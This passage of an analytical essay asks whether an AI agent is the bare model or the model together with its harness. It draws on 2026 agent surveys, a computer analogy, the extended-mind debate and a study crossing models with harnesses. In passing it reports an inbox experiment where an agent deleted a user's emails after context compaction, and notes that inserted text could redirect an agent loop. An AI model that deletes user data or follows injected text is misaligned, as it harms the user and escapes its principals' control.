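Several reviews from 2026 treat the model and its surroundings together as the unit of study. Zhou and colleagues write that agency "emerges from the coupling" of the two, not from the model alone. They prefer to describe an agent as a model operating inside a harness rather than a model with accessories. Guo and colleagues reach a similar position by defining an agent as something that perceives its environment, maintains state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. A bare model can make decisions, but it can't carry out the whole cycle.

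Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw the boundary wider still. They write the system as

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which it acts, and $U$ the person or institution that gives it a task and the authority to carry it out. They argue that people call a system "more agentic" for at least four different reasons: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment. These can vary separately. A company could give a weak model access to its bank account, or give a strong model no access to anything. A benchmark result for $M$ alone would miss that difference.

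The wider the system's boundary, the harder it is to justify stopping there. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that the field has no single definition of a harness, and describes the term as covering everything the model needs and doesn't supply itself. Taken literally, that definition is broad enough to include electricity. The boundary also moves as developers train more planning and error recovery into the model. When a trained model writes good summaries after a one-line request, its parameters do work that once needed a long prompt, though the agent as a whole may do much the same thing as before.

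### A computer that runs on text

Millidge compares the combination to an ordinary computer, in which a processor does one small operation at a time and a program determines the sequence.

| Part of a computer | Part of an agent |
|---|---|
| Processor | Language model |
| Working memory | Context |
| Disk | External memory |
| Drivers for screens, printers and other devices | Tools |
| Program | The harness's code for chaining calls |

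He counts about 100 generated tokens as one operation. By that measure, GPT-4 performed about one operation per second in 2023. Its context of 8,000 tokens reminded him of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. A million-token window is 125 times as large as that GPT-4 context.

The comparison shows why "every token comes from the model" isn't a complete description. A processor carries out every instruction in a spreadsheet program, a chess program and a web browser, but no one can tell which of these is running from how the processor adds two numbers. The same program can also run on different processors, which is a reason to expect some independence between the model and the harness. Millidge expected harnesses to become similarly portable, though he acknowledged that developers usually had to fill them with prompts and workarounds for a particular model.

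He names summarization as a case where the comparison fails. A processor's addition has one correct result, but a text has many acceptable summaries, and a model may write a bad one. Compaction differs from ordinary memory management for the same reason. An operating system that runs short of working memory can copy some of the contents to disk and later read back the same bits, but a model can't recover the original text from a summary.

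A spreadsheet program contains the whole procedure for calculating a budget, but a coding harness usually contains no procedure for repairing a particular bug, so the model has to work one out. Replacing a processor normally leaves a spreadsheet's totals unchanged, while replacing a model can change an agent's entire approach. Comparing the model to a processor and the harness to a program therefore overstates the harness's role if "program" means the part that contains the solution.

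### Coupling and the edge of a system

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people and their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers discuss Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together. Players rotate a shape on the screen partly to find out whether it fits. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers count the on-screen rotation as part of the player's thinking because they would count the same process as thinking if it happened in the head.

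They also observe that if we keep the internal structure and change the external features, "behavior may change completely". For an agent, this amounts to keeping the model and changing the harness.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognition is the core that a person can use anywhere, and that everything else is an add-on. The bare model is a good candidate for such a core, since the same parameters can run in a chat program or a coding agent. Clark and Chalmers are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that reliable access matters more than location. An engineer who always carries a slide rule can count on it much as other people count on their memory. Similarly, a model whose developers trained it in one harness and sell it only in that harness is very reliably coupled to it.

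Adams and Aizawa open their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of assuming that if one thing strongly affects another, it must be part of it. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but aren't part of the muscles.

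This warning holds for agents. Changing the harness may transform an agent's behavior, but that alone doesn't prove that the harness is part of the system. A power failure would also transform the agent's behavior, yet few people would count the power station as part of the system. Adams and Aizawa say that we need an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, unlike the meaning of a stop sign. It is unclear whether anything in an agent, including the model, meets this condition.

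A system doesn't have to be a mind, however. Physiologists treat nerve cells and muscles as parts of the system that moves an arm, even though nerve cells aren't part of a muscle. The fallacy would affect a claim that the harness is part of the *model*, or that a notes file thinks, but not the claim that a model and a harness together make up an agent. Zhou and colleagues limit themselves to something like this last claim. They take from Clark and Chalmers the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, and leave aside the stronger claims about minds.

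The debate also suggests a way to decide which of an agent's surroundings count as part of the system. According to Adams and Aizawa, Clark requires that a resource be reliably available and typically used, that its user trust it more or less automatically, and that its information be easy to access. A summary meets all these conditions, because it is in the context on every call and the model usually builds on it without checking it. A notes file meets them less well, since the model has to open it, and an unfamiliar web page hardly meets them at all.

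Chalmers has since proposed another unit in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, one set of parameters supports a separate entity for each conversation. Compaction complicates the proposal because it replaces most of the memory that is supposed to hold the entity together.

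### Changing the harness and changing the model

These positions are easier to compare if we ask what each predicts when someone changes one part of an agent and keeps the other.

| Position | New harness, same model | New model, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a next-token predictor | The same probabilities for the same context. In a stronger version, about the same ability | Different probabilities, and an ability that follows the model |
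| The harness is the program | A different procedure and different long-run behavior | The same procedure, carried out better or worse |
| Agency lies in the coupling | An effect that depends on which model it is | An effect that depends on which harness it is |

The modest prediction in the first row is true of any harness that only selects the context, but the stronger version is false. GPT-5, for example, did far better on OOLONG-Pairs once a harness let it call a model from code. In Kaplanski's experiments, too, the rule for updating the context affected how easily inserted text could redirect a loop.

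Results from changing the model under a fixed harness count against the claim in the second row. In the ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted far more of the user's rules from its summaries than Claude Opus 4.6 did. The harness ensured that a summary was written, but its contents depended heavily on the model. Some patterns do carry over between models, such as the alternating paraphrases that continued when researchers switched between four models.

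Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind recursive language models, tested both changes together in *When Agents Fail*. They combined four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents) with four models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen. They collected 52,168 runs across six benchmarks, including runs of two agents with their makers' own harnesses. They recorded how well each agent did its tasks and, separately, how often it finished properly, meaning that the run ended normally and left something the benchmark could score. An agent can finish properly with a wrong answer, or complete part of a task and then crash.

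To find out whether the effects of model and harness simply add up, they calculated an interaction residual. If $v_{m,h}$ is the rate of proper finishes for model $m$ in harness $h$, and a dot stands for an average, the residual is

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Suppose that model A finishes properly 90 percent of the time in harness X and 70 percent in harness Y, while model B finishes properly 60 percent of the time in X and 80 percent in Y. Model A averages 80 percent, each harness averages 75, and the overall average is also 75. If the effects of model and harness were additive, A would finish 80 percent of its runs in X. The actual rate is 10 points higher, and this difference is the residual. If every residual were zero, we could rate models and harnesses separately and predict the result of any combination from those ratings.

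Zhang and colleagues found that the residuals weren't zero and that their signs changed from one benchmark to another. The ranking of the harnesses also depended on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues mention another study, based on reported software issues, in which some failures occurred only when a certain model's behavior was combined with a certain harness's way of parsing output or handling context, so those failures can't be attributed to either part alone.

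The OpenCode harness ranked first when Zhang and colleagues combined the results across models. They also divided each agent's score by the best score its model achieved in any harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on this measure, which suggests that its results depended less on the harness than those of the other models.

These results support the coupling view, at least for whole tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of compaction. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools, error handling and context management, and any of these could have caused a difference.

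### Facts or words

Supporters of the predictor view can accept all of these results, because the probabilities still come from $p_\theta$ and a predictor given different text will produce different output. Supporters of the loop view can also accept that each call is next-token prediction. If the two sides agree about what would happen in every experiment of this kind, they disagree only about which object to call "the system", and no experiment can settle that.

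People usually draw factual conclusions from what they call the system, though. Some infer from "it only predicts the next token" that an agent can't carry out a long task, or that a model's test results will hold in any harness. Others might infer from "the loop is a new system" that the model's training no longer matters much. The evidence counts against all three conclusions.

The choice of unit also affects how researchers work. Clark and Chalmers argue that treating thought and its tools as one process changes how scientists investigate it, so the choice is not only about terminology. Similarly, a researcher who regards an agent's model as the system will test the model and may report a score without naming the harness. Zhu and Cai argue that such a score is often a property of the whole system, since changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can alter the result without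 changing the weights. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted no email before compaction, so a test that ended there would have missed the deletions that followed.

### Does any program in a loop become a new kind of thing?

If a model in a loop counts as a different system from the model alone, then running any program repeatedly might seem to create a different system too, which would make the distinction trivial.

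Some loops do little more than repeat a single call. For example, a script might use a model to translate 1,000 product names in separate calls. No call affects any other, so the error rate on a sample of calls is a good guide to the whole job.

When a harness compacts a model's context, one call's output helps determine the next call's input. Ordinary text generation already has this kind of feedback, but a compacting harness also replaces earlier text with the model's own summary. Whether this makes a new kind of system depends on the property considered, because the loop may give a system more usable memory without changing its training objective.

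By this standard, many older programs also differ in kind from their parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation all have agentic loops. A typical chess engine contains a function that scores one position, and search code that applies it to many possible positions before choosing a move. Every score comes from that function, but "position scorer" would be a poor description of a program that can beat a grandmaster. It seems reasonable to say that the search makes the engine different in kind from its scoring function, and the same reasoning can apply to a language model and its loop without a special rule for language models.

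Even people who study agents decide partly by convention what counts as one. Guo and colleagues exclude fixed automation scripts that don't revise their behavior when their observations change, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes rule-based automation.

The objection does defeat any claim that the loop is new. Marcus says the pioneers of AI would have instantly recognized the loop in Claude Code. The component inside it is less familiar, because a self-summarizing model writes the text from which it continues its work. A chess engine's scoring function doesn't write the game record that the engine plays from.
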